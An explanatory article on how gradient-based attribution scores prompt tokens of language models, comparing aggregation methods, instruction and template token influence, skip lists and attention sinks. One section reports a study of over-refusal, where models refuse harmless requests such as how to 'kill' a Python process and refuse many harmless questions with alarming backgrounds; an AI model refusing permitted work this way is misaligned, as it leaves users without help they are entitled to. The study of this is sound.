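# Interpreting attribution to prompt tokens in gradient-based explanations of language model outputs

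## How gradient-based methods score the tokens of a prompt

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. For a language model, these methods give each piece of the input text an attribution score, which estimates how much that piece contributed to a chosen output. Many papers call this score "saliency". Developers use the scores to debug prompts, and researchers use them to study which parts of a long input a model relies on.

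*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical use. A model that suggests restaurant dishes recommends a quiche to a user who cannot eat eggs. The developer sees a high score on a line about onion soup in one of the prompt's worked examples, and finds a copying mistake next to that line. The example recommends the soup to someone who dislikes onions. The developer corrects the example and runs the model again.

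Large scores often fall on an instruction or a formatting marker, where their meaning is unclear. To see why this happens, we need to know what the methods compute.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A fragment may not mean anything. The tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, gives the example of "Palm", which Llama 2's tokenizer can split into "Pal" and "m". Each fragment then gets its own score.

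The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the result.

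The model uses the vector at the final position to compute one raw number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model chooses the next token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a fifteen-token answer takes fifteen predictions.

Gradient-based attribution methods rely on every step from the embeddings to the logits being differentiable. They can therefore calculate how a tiny change to the embedding of "glucose" would affect a logit, even though the word itself can't be changed by a tiny amount. The scores describe the effects of small changes to embeddings, so any conclusion about words is an inference from them.

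### The parts of a chat prompt

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens like any other language model, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. Software converts the conversation into one sequence and inserts control tokens to show who is speaking. In the format in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, a start-of-text marker comes first. A pair of markers encloses each speaker's role (system, user, assistant or tool), and an end-of-turn marker closes each message. The prompt ends with an assistant header, which signals that the model should answer. Without this header, the model may continue the user's message instead.

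These markers differ between models. Hugging Face compares two chat models that use different markers despite sharing a base model, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

The prompt below is the running example. It is a shortened variant of one that Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* to study how models judge a patient's diabetes risk.

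| Place in the prompt | Content | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker and system header | template |
| 2 | "Classify the patient's risk of diabetes. Answer HIGH or LOW." | instruction |
| 3 | end-of-turn marker and user header | template |
| 4 | "The patient is 50 years old. Plasma glucose: 148 mg/dL." | context |
| 5 | "Is the risk HIGH or LOW?" | question |
| 6 | end-of-turn marker and assistant header | template |

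"Prompt" here means all six rows, which are everything the model receives before it writes its answer. Template tokens are the formatting markers that the chat format adds. Instruction tokens specify what the model should do, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Context tokens are part of the supplied material, in this case the facts about the patient.

Some tokens could fit more than one group in the table, so whoever sorts them has to decide where they belong. For example, the question repeats part of the instruction, and the Llama format puts some ordinary words in the system message, giving a knowledge cut-off date and the current date. Liu and colleagues gave the model the chat-template text but left it out of their printed heatmaps. Those heatmaps still open with the two dates.

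### From a target to one number per token

The analyst first chooses a target, a single number that depends on the model's output. For the running prompt, an obvious target is the logit of "HIGH" as the next token, though its probability would also work. When the answer is longer than one token, the target can be the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which *ABLE* (2026) uses for the answer options of multiple-choice questions. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also explains the whole distribution over next tokens, or the model's uncertainty. A target can also be contrastive, measuring the difference between two possible outputs.

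These choices can give different scores. If a prompt token raises all the logits by the same amount, the logit of "HIGH" goes up but its probability doesn't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The gradient of an output token's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. An effect shared by all the logits therefore shows up when the target is a logit but cancels when the target is a log-probability.

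With the target fixed, the calculation has three steps.

1. Run the model forward on the prompt. If the target involves an answer of several tokens, feed in the answer as well and record the probability that the model assigns to each of them. Researchers call this "teacher forcing".
2. Run backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train neural networks, from the target S back to the embeddings. For each token *i* with embedding xᵢ, this gives the gradient gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ. The gradient is a vector of the same length as the embedding, and each component is the rate at which S changes when the matching component of the embedding changes.
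3. Reduce each gradient vector to one number.

A single backward pass computes the gradients for all tokens, which is a large part of these methods' appeal. The alternative, ablation, removes or replaces tokens and measures how the output changes, so it requires a new run of the model for every token or group of tokens.

The third step is where methods part ways. The gradient norm uses only the size of the gradient:

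L1 gradient norm of token *i* = |gᵢ₁| + |gᵢ₂| + … + |gᵢd|

Here *d* is the number of components. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses this L1 version. Tenney and colleagues use the L2 version, the square root of the sum of the squared components. Either way, the result measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the token's embedding. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether the token pushes the output towards "HIGH" or away from it.

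Gradient times input brings in the embedding itself, through a dot product:

gradient times input of token *i* = xᵢ · gᵢ = xᵢ₁gᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂gᵢ₂ + … + xᵢdgᵢd

A positive score means that the token, as it stands, pushes the target up. If the target were a linear function of the token's embedding, shrinking that embedding to zero would lower the target by exactly the score. Transformers are far from linear, so the score is only a first-order approximation of this change, and a vector of zeros is a debatable stand-in for an absent word. Integrated gradients, a related method that takes more computation, averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one.

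One can compute the same dot product deeper in the network by using a token's internal activation instead of its embedding. Liu and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their target was the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW", with capitalisation variants of each word pooled. For one patient, the tokens with the highest impact in the first layer included "diabetes", "pregnancies", "glucose" and "148". When they added a sentence saying that missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, "148" and "diabetes" moved from the "HIGH" side towards the "LOW" side, a change that only a signed score can show.

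Attribution was minimal in the last layer, as the architecture implies. After that layer, only the final position feeds the prediction, so the gradient at every earlier token is zero. The comparison covers a single patient and served as an illustration, but it shows that a token's score also depends on the layer at which the analyst measures it.

### How aggregation changes the result

How a token's vector is reduced to one number can reverse a ranking. For example, if token A has embedding (1, −2) and gradient (3, 1), multiplying them component by component gives 3 and −2, which add up to a dot product of 1. The L1 norm of the gradient is 3 + 1 = 4. Some analysts instead take the L2 norm of the elementwise product, which here is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6.

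These numbers are on different scales, so the relevant comparison is between token A and other tokens. Suppose token B has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (1, 1).

| Way of reducing to one number | Token A | Token B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| signed dot product (gradient times input) | 1 | 2 | B |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 4 | 2 | A |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 3.2 | 1.4 | A |
| L2 norm of the elementwise product | 3.6 | 1.4 | A |

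Token A scores lower under the dot product because its two components have opposite signs and mostly cancel. The norms discard the signs, so nothing cancels. The dot product is the right summary for estimating, to first order, how the whole embedding affects the target, while a norm is more suitable for finding out whether the model responds to the token at all.

The same disagreement occurs in real models. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) scored a sentence from a film review using BERT, an earlier transformer, trained to classify text. The token "eastwood" ranked highest under the L2 gradient norm and lowest under gradient times input. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have taken the result as evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on which method they used.

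They then built a test with a known answer. They planted invented tokens in the training data, made these tokens determine the label, and confirmed that the trained models had learned the rule. A good method should rank the planted token first. On short film reviews with one planted token, the L1 and L2 gradient norms did so for BERT in 99% of cases. The mean of the same gradients' components did so in only about 41%, and gradient times input in 29%. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, gradient times input ranked the planted token first every time, the L2 norm in 95% of cases and the mean in 28%. These were small classifiers, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to today's chat models, but the warning about the reduction step still applies because chat models offer the same choice of formulas.

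To score a whole phrase or paragraph, the analyst has to aggregate again, this time across tokens. Suppose three tokens of an instruction score 3, −3 and 1. Their signed sum is 1, their absolute sum is 7, and their mean absolute score is about 2.3. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign of each token's score to separate the tokens that favour a desirable answer from those that favour an undesirable one. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) takes absolute values before combining tokens. This prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the result no longer shows which answer a passage supports.

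### Attribution share and the length of a passage

To compare groups of tokens, it is convenient to express their scores as a fraction of the total. If sᵢ is the score of token *i* and G is a group of tokens, such as the instruction, then

attribution share of G = (sum of |sᵢ| over the tokens in G) ÷ (sum of |sᵢ| over all tokens)

Longer passages receive more of the total attribution. Suppose a tokenizer splits the example prompt into 60 tokens, of which 14 are instruction tokens and 22 are context tokens, and every token has the same score. The instruction's share is 23% and the context's is 37%. If the developer adds 40 tokens about tone and politeness to the instruction and all the scores stay equal, the instruction's share rises to 54% and the context's falls to 22%, though no token has become more important than any other.

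Tenney and colleagues, whose tool sums scores over words, sentences or paragraphs, acknowledge that long segments may look more important than they are. In their informal trials this caused little trouble, and short, unimportant segments such as punctuation did not receive high scores. These results offer some reassurance to someone scanning a heatmap for a bug, but weaker support for a claim such as "the instruction accounts for half of the answer".

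Chen and colleagues prompt models with up to 2,000 short texts at once and ask for the label that most of the texts share. To correct for length, they average the absolute scores of each text's tokens, then rescale the averages so that 1 means an equal share. Many texts in the middle of the prompt fall below 1. The denominator excludes instruction and template tokens, so the results show how attribution is spread among the texts, but not whether the texts received more or less than the instruction did.

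Another remedy is to compare the same passage under two conditions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this in an experiment that traces outputs to learned internal features instead of raw tokens. The researchers wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and computed each paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution. They did this for eight queries that each called for one particular paragraph, and for a neutral query, to see how much a paragraph's share rose over the neutral query. Some paragraphs may get a large share whatever the user asks, perhaps because they are long, and the comparison corrects for this.

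### A two-token example

Length does not explain everything. An instruction can earn a large score even when it consists of a single token, and a very small model is enough to show how. Let the prompt have two tokens, each with an embedding of just one number: an instruction u and a piece of content c. The model multiplies them:

f = u × c, with u = 2 and c = 3, so f = 6

Suppose the output is u × c, where u = 2 represents the instruction token and c = 3 represents the content token. The gradient with respect to u is c, so gradient times input gives the instruction a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to c is u, so the content's score is 3 × 2 = 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output of 6 that they are meant to explain.

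If either u or c drops to zero, the output falls by 6, so each score correctly measures the effect of removing that token alone. But the two scores cannot be read as portions of the output, as they could in a model that adds its inputs. With f = u + c, the output would be 5 and the scores would be 2 and 3.

In this model the instruction works as a gate. It contains no information about the patient, but it determines how strongly that information affects the output. Gradient times input gives the instruction as much credit as all the content tokens combined. If the content consists of three tokens, each equal to 1, and the model computes f = u × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) with u = 2, the output is again 6. Each content token now scores 2, while the instruction still scores 6. Sorting the tokens by score therefore puts the instruction first, with three times the score of any fact about the patient.

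The instruction's score also depends on the content. If u stays at 2 and c changes from 3 to −3, as if the next patient were healthy, the instruction's score changes from 6 to −6, although its text is the same. A heatmap would mark the instruction as supporting "HIGH" for the first patient and "LOW" for the second.

Switching to the gradient norm does not remove the problem. In the original example, the norm is 3 for the instruction and 2 for the content, so the instruction now scores higher. Real transformers contain many products of this kind, such as attention weights multiplying the information they pass on, but they also contain other operations, and the toy model does not show how often gating causes a large score.

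### What to do with a large score on an instruction

Suppose that "Answer HIGH or LOW" and the assistant header get most of the attribution in the running prompt, while "148" gets little. This result would be unsurprising, because Yin and Neubig found that with GPT-2, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token immediately before the prediction. In a chat prompt, that token is part of the template. The analyst has to decide what the large scores mean and whether to keep the tokens that have them in the analysis.

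Researchers have dealt with these scores in four ways. Some take them as a sign of real influence. Tenney and colleagues, for example, treat a high score on a newly added principle as evidence that the principle is working. Others exclude certain tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes formatting markers on the grounds that they carry none of the meaning of the question. Yin and Neubig change the target of the explanation, so that the scores explain why the model wrote one word instead of another. Finally, an analyst can ignore the scores, remove or rewrite the instruction, and measure how the answer changes.

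## The view that high scores on instructions show real influence

The most direct reading of a large score on "Answer HIGH or LOW" is that the model's answer depends on those words. An analyst who accepts this reading keeps the instruction and template tokens in the analysis, even when they rank far above the facts about the patient.

### The case for keeping every token

A model computes its output from the whole prompt. Without the instruction and the question, the prompt in the running example would only describe a patient, and the model might reply with advice about diet. "HIGH" would then be an unlikely next word, whatever the glucose reading. An explanation that includes only the glucose reading therefore omits part of why the model answered "HIGH". Likewise, the instruction's large score in the toy model f = u × c was correct because the output depends on both factors.

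Leaving tokens out also distorts the shares of those that remain. Suppose the instruction and template tokens hold 70% of the attribution and "148" holds 12%. If the analyst drops the instruction and template tokens and recalculates the shares, "148" rises to 40%, although the model has not changed. A reader who sees only the second figure will overestimate the role of glucose.

People compute attribution scores because they don't know which parts of a prompt matter, and an analyst who discards the tokens that look unimportant can't discover that one of them was important. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), which applies attribution to prompts for optimisation tasks, starts from the open question of whether all input tokens contribute equally and positively. In Sequence Salience, the debugging tool by Tenney and colleagues, the user clicks on a word, sentence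 or paragraph of the model's response, and the tool scores and colours all the text before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. When the user edits the prompt, the tool runs the model again so the user can compare the new heatmap with the old one.

### Evidence that models depend on format words

Ablation experiments support the claim that models rely on words with little meaning of their own. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from solved examples in the prompt. One of their prompts gives an instruction to sort news articles into four categories, then four articles with their categories, then a new article. They divided the tokens of the examples into three types:

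- template tokens, which are the words and line breaks that frame every example, such as "Article:" and "Answer:"
- stopword tokens, such as punctuation and conjunctions
- content tokens, which are the rest of the articles' text.

Their "template tokens" are ordinary text that the prompt's writer adds, unlike the markers that chat software inserts, so "field names" is a clearer term here. The instruction and the correct categories stayed visible throughout, so the results do not cover instruction tokens.

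In the first experiment, the model processed the whole prompt, but the researchers blocked the new article from attending to one type of token in the examples. Other tokens in the examples could still attend to the blocked ones. The table shows the average accuracy on six classification datasets and the change in percentage points when the researchers blocked each type.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Content blocked | Stopwords blocked | Field names blocked |
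|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

The content tokens matter more than this table suggests. When Bai and colleagues deleted them from the prompt instead of blocking attention to them, the first-generation Llama 7B scored 54.9%, compared with 72.8% under blocking. The model had evidently stored information from the articles at the positions of the field names and stopwords, where the tokens of the new article could still attend to it.

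This complicates the link to gradient scores, which these experiments did not measure. Blocking attention to "Answer:" cuts off everything the model has stored at that position, including information from the article. A gradient at the embeddings assigns credit differently, because backpropagation traces the stored information back to the article's words. Those words can score highly even if the model uses them only through "Answer:". A 33-point loss from blocking the field names is therefore no reason to expect a large gradient score on them.

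The other experiments changed the text. Deleting the field names but keeping the line breaks reduced accuracy to 0% for every model size and task. Accuracy returned to its original level when the researchers put back only the last token of the prompt, and they suspect that without it the model had no cue to produce a category. When they instead replaced the field names with nonsense strings, using the same strings in every example, Llama 7B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 15.5%, while Llama 33B's fell only from 81.6% to 68.2%. Using different strings in each example lowered accuracy further, most of all for Llama 13B, which fell from 49.3% to 24.3%. The wording of the field names and their repetition therefore both affect accuracy, though how much depends on the model.

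Blocking had a much smaller effect on Gemma 3 4B, the newest model in the study. On three of the datasets, its average accuracy was 81.4% with the field names blocked and 85.6% with the content blocked, a gap of 4 points, compared with 52 points for Llama 2 7B. But Gemma's accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers blocked the field names and stopwords together. The model could apparently use either type when the other was blocked, so blocking one type at a time can miss a dependence on both.

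### Instruction scores and instruction following

If scores on instructions reflect real influence, they should be higher when a model follows its instructions than when it ignores them. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* using LLaMA and Vicuna. LLaMA had learned only to continue text. Vicuna is LLaMA after instruction tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with suitable responses.

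They defined the importance of a prompt token as the fall in an output token's probability when the prompt token is absent. To save computation, they estimated this fall with gradient times input. They then combined the estimates into a measure called importance density:

1. For each token of the response, divide the scores of all prompt tokens by the highest score.
2. Keep only the prompt tokens that reach more than 70% of the highest score, and give each of them 1, 2 or 3 points depending on how close it comes.
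3. For each prompt token, add up its points across the response and divide the sum by their L4 norm, which is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers.

Density is high for prompt tokens that influence many parts of the response. A prompt token with 3 points for a single response token has a density of 3 ÷ 3 = 1. If it has 3 points for each of 16 response tokens, its density is 48 ÷ 6 = 8.

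The researchers marked the instruction sentences by hand. They labelled a response as "followed" if it contained some useful information, whether or not its facts were right. The table shows the average density of the instruction words, scaled further to make the prompts comparable.

| Dataset | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
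| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

The difference between followed and unfollowed responses is statistically significant on all three datasets. The difference between the two models is significant on the first two but not on MT-Bench, the smallest (p = 0.08). *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), a separate study of attention, fits this pattern. It measured how much attention changed when an instruction was attached to ordinary sentences. The change shrank in the deeper layers of LLaMA but grew in those of Vicuna and Alpaca, another tuned version of LLaMA.

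Two of the cases that Wu and colleagues describe show how the density can mislead. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, Vicuna repeated the question's wording in four contradictory statements. The instruction still scored highly because the model was copying it. In the other case, Vicuna rewrote a wordy sentence quite well, but the strongest instruction scores fell on "The sentence you", the first three words of the prompt, rather than on "Rewrite". The field names "Input:" and "Output:" also scored like instructions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model only appeared to follow the instruction. It is at least as plausible that the scores fell on the wrong tokens, since the first tokens of a prompt often receive attention regardless of their meaning.

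Another weakness of the comparison between the models is that each was scored on its own responses. The scores therefore do not separate a change in how the model uses instructions from a change in what it writes. The study also did not remove any instruction words to check whether the estimated falls in probability were accurate.

Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, provide stronger evidence because they made the model's output depend on the scores. At each step, their method takes up to five of the most probable next tokens, discards any with a probability below 5%, calculates how much total attribution the instruction receives for each remaining candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest total. In their example, the instruction requires the keyword "royal" in a description of Edinburgh. The model's most probable next word is "festival",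 but the instruction receives more attribution for "royal", so the method picks it.

They calculated the scores in two ways, using gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit's value backwards through the network with special rules for attention and normalisation. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every constraint in a test with 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as length limits and required words. The last column is for context-aware decoding, a rival method that runs the model with and without the instruction and favours tokens that the instruction makes more likely.

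| Model | Most probable token | Guided by gradient times input | Guided by relevance propagation | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 70.8 | 79.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.2 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7 | 80.6 | 86.0 | 81.0 |

Llama's 13-point gain with relevance propagation would be hard to explain if the scores were noise. Gradient times input, however, helped two models only a little and made Gemma worse. In a second test, which used multi-turn conversations, it slightly reduced compliance for all three. Context-aware decoding, which in effect ablates the instruction, produced more compliant responses than gradient times input on every model in the table, though a language model judge rated their quality lower.

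Relevance propagation also lowered response quality. For Llama, the judge's rating fell from 81.3% to 73.2%, and one response became a single run-on sentence. When Komorowski and colleagues applied the method only at steps where the model was uncertain, the rating was 76.4% and compliance was 74.5%.

The sign of the scores turned out to matter. If an instruction forbids the word "night", that word in the instruction gives the candidate "night" a negative score, and the method avoids the candidate. A gradient norm or an attribution share would lose the sign.

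The method also works for context tokens. When it favoured candidates with high attribution on a supplied document, Llama's recall of the correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 52.4% to 59.8%. In all these experiments, however, the method compares the attribution scores of different candidate words on the same part of the prompt. It never compares the instruction with the rest of the prompt for a single output, as someone reading a heatmap does. The results therefore support the claim that "royal" depends on the instruction more than "festival" does, but they don't show that "royal" depends on the instruction more than on the question about Edinburgh.

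### Reading a change in scores as a change in reliance

Some researchers compare scores before and after changing the model or the prompt. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, a study of safety training. Models often react to alarming words instead of likely harm, for example by refusing to explain how to "kill" a Python process. The researchers built 600 requests by pairing background sentences that sound either risky or harmless with questions that are either harmful or harmless to answer.

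They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 4,000 responses that reason about consequences. To see what had changed, they calculated gradient times input for the first six tokens of the model's responses and summed the scores over the background and over the question. The question had clearly higher positive scores only in the newly trained model. In the original model and two others with different safety training, the scores were more balanced or negative. The researchers took this as a sign that the new model bases its decisions on the question rather than the background.

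Their benchmark can test this reading because it includes harmful questions with harmless-sounding backgrounds and harmless questions with alarming backgrounds. The second column below gives the percentage of these harmful questions that each model answered, and the third gives the percentage of these harmless questions that it refused. Assuming every unanswered request was a refusal, the last column shows how many percentage points more often the model refused the harmful questions than the harmless ones. A larger number means the question outweighs the background by more.

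| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused | Difference in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 60.6% | 26.0% | 13.4 |
| trained on answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 16.4 |
| trained on general safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 25.5 |
| trained on reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 30.1 |

The behaviour moves in the direction the scores suggest, but the two models trained to reason behave much more alike than their attribution scores imply. The choice of target may be one reason. The training responses for these two models begin with written reasoning, so their first six tokens probably come before any decision to refuse. The other two models may begin their answer within six tokens. Wu, Quan and colleagues describe their attribution analysis as limited to "surface-level correlations" and recommend counterfactual interventions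 as future work.

Tenney and colleagues compare heatmaps before and after edits to a prompt. In one case, a developer adds two principles to the restaurant prompt, that the analysis should be brief and that the recommendation should be clear about dietary restrictions. The model now describes the quiche as unsuitable for a user who can't eat eggs. The second principle and the model's own analysis sentence both have high scores. Editing the prompt and rerunning the model is an intervention, and it shows that a better answer followed the edit as a whole. The developer did not test each principle separately, so the heatmap is the only evidence that the second principle was responsible.

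In another case, a model makes an arithmetic error in a school maths problem, and the heatmap shows scores spread evenly over all the earlier numbers. The developer suspects that the calculation notes in the prompt are distracting the model and removes them. The scores then concentrate on the numbers needed for the calculation, as the developer hoped, but the answer is still wrong. Tenney and colleagues accept that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior" but recommend them as useful heuristics.

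### Whether to use the format and which answer to give

The main difficulty for this view is that an instruction can influence an output in two ways. It can make the model answer in the required format, or it can make one permitted answer more likely than another. For the running prompt, let F be the probability that the next word is either "HIGH" or "LOW", and let q be the probability of "HIGH" given that it is one of these two. Then

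probability of "HIGH" = F × q

and therefore

log-probability of "HIGH" = log F + log q

The following figures are invented, but they show what can happen.

| Prompt | F | q | Probability of "HIGH" |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| without the instruction and question | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| with a glucose reading of 90 instead of 148 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Removing the instruction and question lowers the log-probability of "HIGH" by about 3.0, while changing the glucose reading lowers it by about 1.0. A method that ranks the instruction first is therefore correct for this target. But the instruction does not favour "HIGH" over "LOW" here, and it would score just as high for a patient whose answer was "LOW". A doctor who asks why the model considers this patient high-risk wants to know what affects q, which the instruction's score does not measure.

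The accuracy losses that Bai and colleagues measured reflect both kinds of influence. When they blocked attention to the field names, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on four-way news classification fell from 85.0% to 0.9%. Guessing among the four categories would give about 25%, so the model must usually have failed to write a valid category. The same failure explains the 0% accuracy after they deleted the field names, which fits their suspicion about the missing cue. The densities of Wu, Yao and colleagues also concern the first kind of influence, because a response counted as "followed" even if it was factually wrong.

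Sometimes the analyst wants to explain the format itself. If the prompt includes an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format that begins with a curly bracket, a high score on that instruction helps explain why the model wrote the bracket instead of "Here". Instructions can also change q. Liu and colleagues added a sentence about missed cases and false alarms to their diabetes prompt. That sentence doesn't describe the patient, but it could reasonably shift the threshold at which a model classifies a risk as high. An analyst who excluded every instruction token would miss such an effect.

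A score alone can't distinguish these cases, and none of the studies above tested gradient scores in a way that could. Bai and colleagues intervened on the prompt and on attention, but had no gradient scores to check. Komorowski and colleagues used the scores to change the output and measured the benefit, but didn't alter the high-scoring tokens. Tenney and colleagues edited prompts in a few illustrative cases. Neither *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* nor *Read the Scene, Not the Script* compared the scores with the effect of removing the tokens. A removal test would also have to record the effects on F and q separately, because the probability of "HIGH" falls whether the instruction affects F or q.

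## The view that some prompt tokens should be excluded

Some researchers leave out tokens that appear in every prompt, on the grounds that their scores fill the heatmap without revealing anything about the case being explained. For example, a doctor who asks why a model classified one patient as high-risk already knows that the prompt opens with a start-of-text marker and asks for "HIGH" or "LOW", as every other patient's prompt does.

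### The case for filtering

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with the explanations it then gives for them. The researchers score each question's tokens twice, once with the answer as the target and once with the explanation, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if both sets rank the tokens in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. A high correlation suggests that the explanation draws on the same words as the answer.

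The researchers exclude formatting markers to reduce noise, because the markers "do not reflect actual semantic content". An invented example shows how much the markers could distort the measurement. Suppose a prompt has five formatting markers and five question tokens, and each token is scored once for the answer and once for the explanation. The markers get the five highest scores both times, in the same order, while the question tokens come out in opposite orders. The correlation is −1 over the question tokens but 0.76 over all ten. Someone who kept the markers would conclude that the explanation matched the answer.

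The real correlations are low enough for such distortions to matter. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 when the researchers used LIME, a method that repeatedly replaces random tokens and fits a linear model to the results. Among five explanations of the same answer, the worst averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. The researchers then trained the model to prefer its best-ranked explanations, so a distorted correlation would also have distorted the training. They do not report the correlations with the markers included, so the size of the effect is unknown.

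Filtering also suits comparisons between prompts that share a template. If two prompts differ only in the glucose reading, the markers cannot be the reason for a difference between the answers. The markers' scores may still differ, as the instruction's score did in the toy model when the content changed sign, but the change in the glucose reading causes that difference.

Some analysts exclude far more than markers. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) extracts scores only for the text the model has to classify and leaves out the words that describe the task. In the running prompt, that would leave only the facts about the patient.

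### What skip lists contain

A skip list is a list of tokens to exclude. The one in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* covers the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and has six entries:

- the marker that opens a role header
- the marker that closes a role header
- the end-of-turn marker
- the start-of-text marker
- a tokenizer symbol for a new line
- a tokenizer symbol for an arrow.

This narrow filter does not remove the role names between the header markers, such as "user", or the study's instruction to choose the most plausible answer. In the running prompt, it would remove most of the template tokens and keep the instruction, the context and the question.

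The list of skipped tokens also leaves out stopwords and punctuation, because their contribution "may still reflect the model's learned reasoning behavior". *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that punctuation marks often collect information from the tokens before them. But the study that provides the list contradicts itself about punctuation. Its main text gives punctuation as an example of what it skips, and its implementation notes mention a list of "formatting and punctuation tokens". The itemised list, which contains no punctuation marks, is probably the accurate account.

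The study calculated its scores with Captum, which has a `skip_tokens` option that can be set in two places. Captum's tutorial uses both to skip Llama 2's start-of-text marker. Setting the option in the input definition removes the marker from the tokens that receive scores. Setting it in the attribution call removes the marker from the answer being explained. The second setting corrects for Llama 2's tokenizer, which puts a start marker before any text it encodes, including the answer. Without it, the target would include the probability of a stray marker between the prompt and the answer. Captum ignores this second setting if it generates the answer itself.

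The effect of the first setting depends on the attribution method. With ablation, Captum leaves the start marker in place and replaces only the other tokens. With gradient methods, it scores every token and then discards the scores of the skipped ones. It does not rescale the remaining scores, but the heatmap can look very different because Captum gives the largest displayed score the darkest colour. If the start marker scores 10 and "148" scores 2, "148" looks pale. Without the marker's score, "148" may be the darkest token, although its score is still 2.

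### Why the first token draws attention

Start-of-text markers are obvious candidates for a skip list because they are usually attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention whatever their meaning. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and decide how much to read from each earlier position. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, report that in widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In a typical prompt, nearly 80% of all attention in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 goes to the start marker, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

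A common explanation is that the softmax function forces each head's attention weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The vector this head reads from the start marker is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the result when it attends there.

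Barbero and colleagues argue that models need this switch because repeated attention mixes the tokens' vectors until they become too similar. To test the idea, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start marker.

They also trained small models of about 120 million parameters to see what happens without the marker. In the table, "sinks" is the percentage of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text.

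| Start marker in training | Test input | Sinks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| always in first place | marker and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| always in first place | text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| not fixed in first place | marker and text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| not fixed in first place | text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |

A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 130 on average. Removing the marker has little effect on the other model, because it uses whatever token comes first as its sink. How much a model relies on the start marker therefore depends on how developers trained it.

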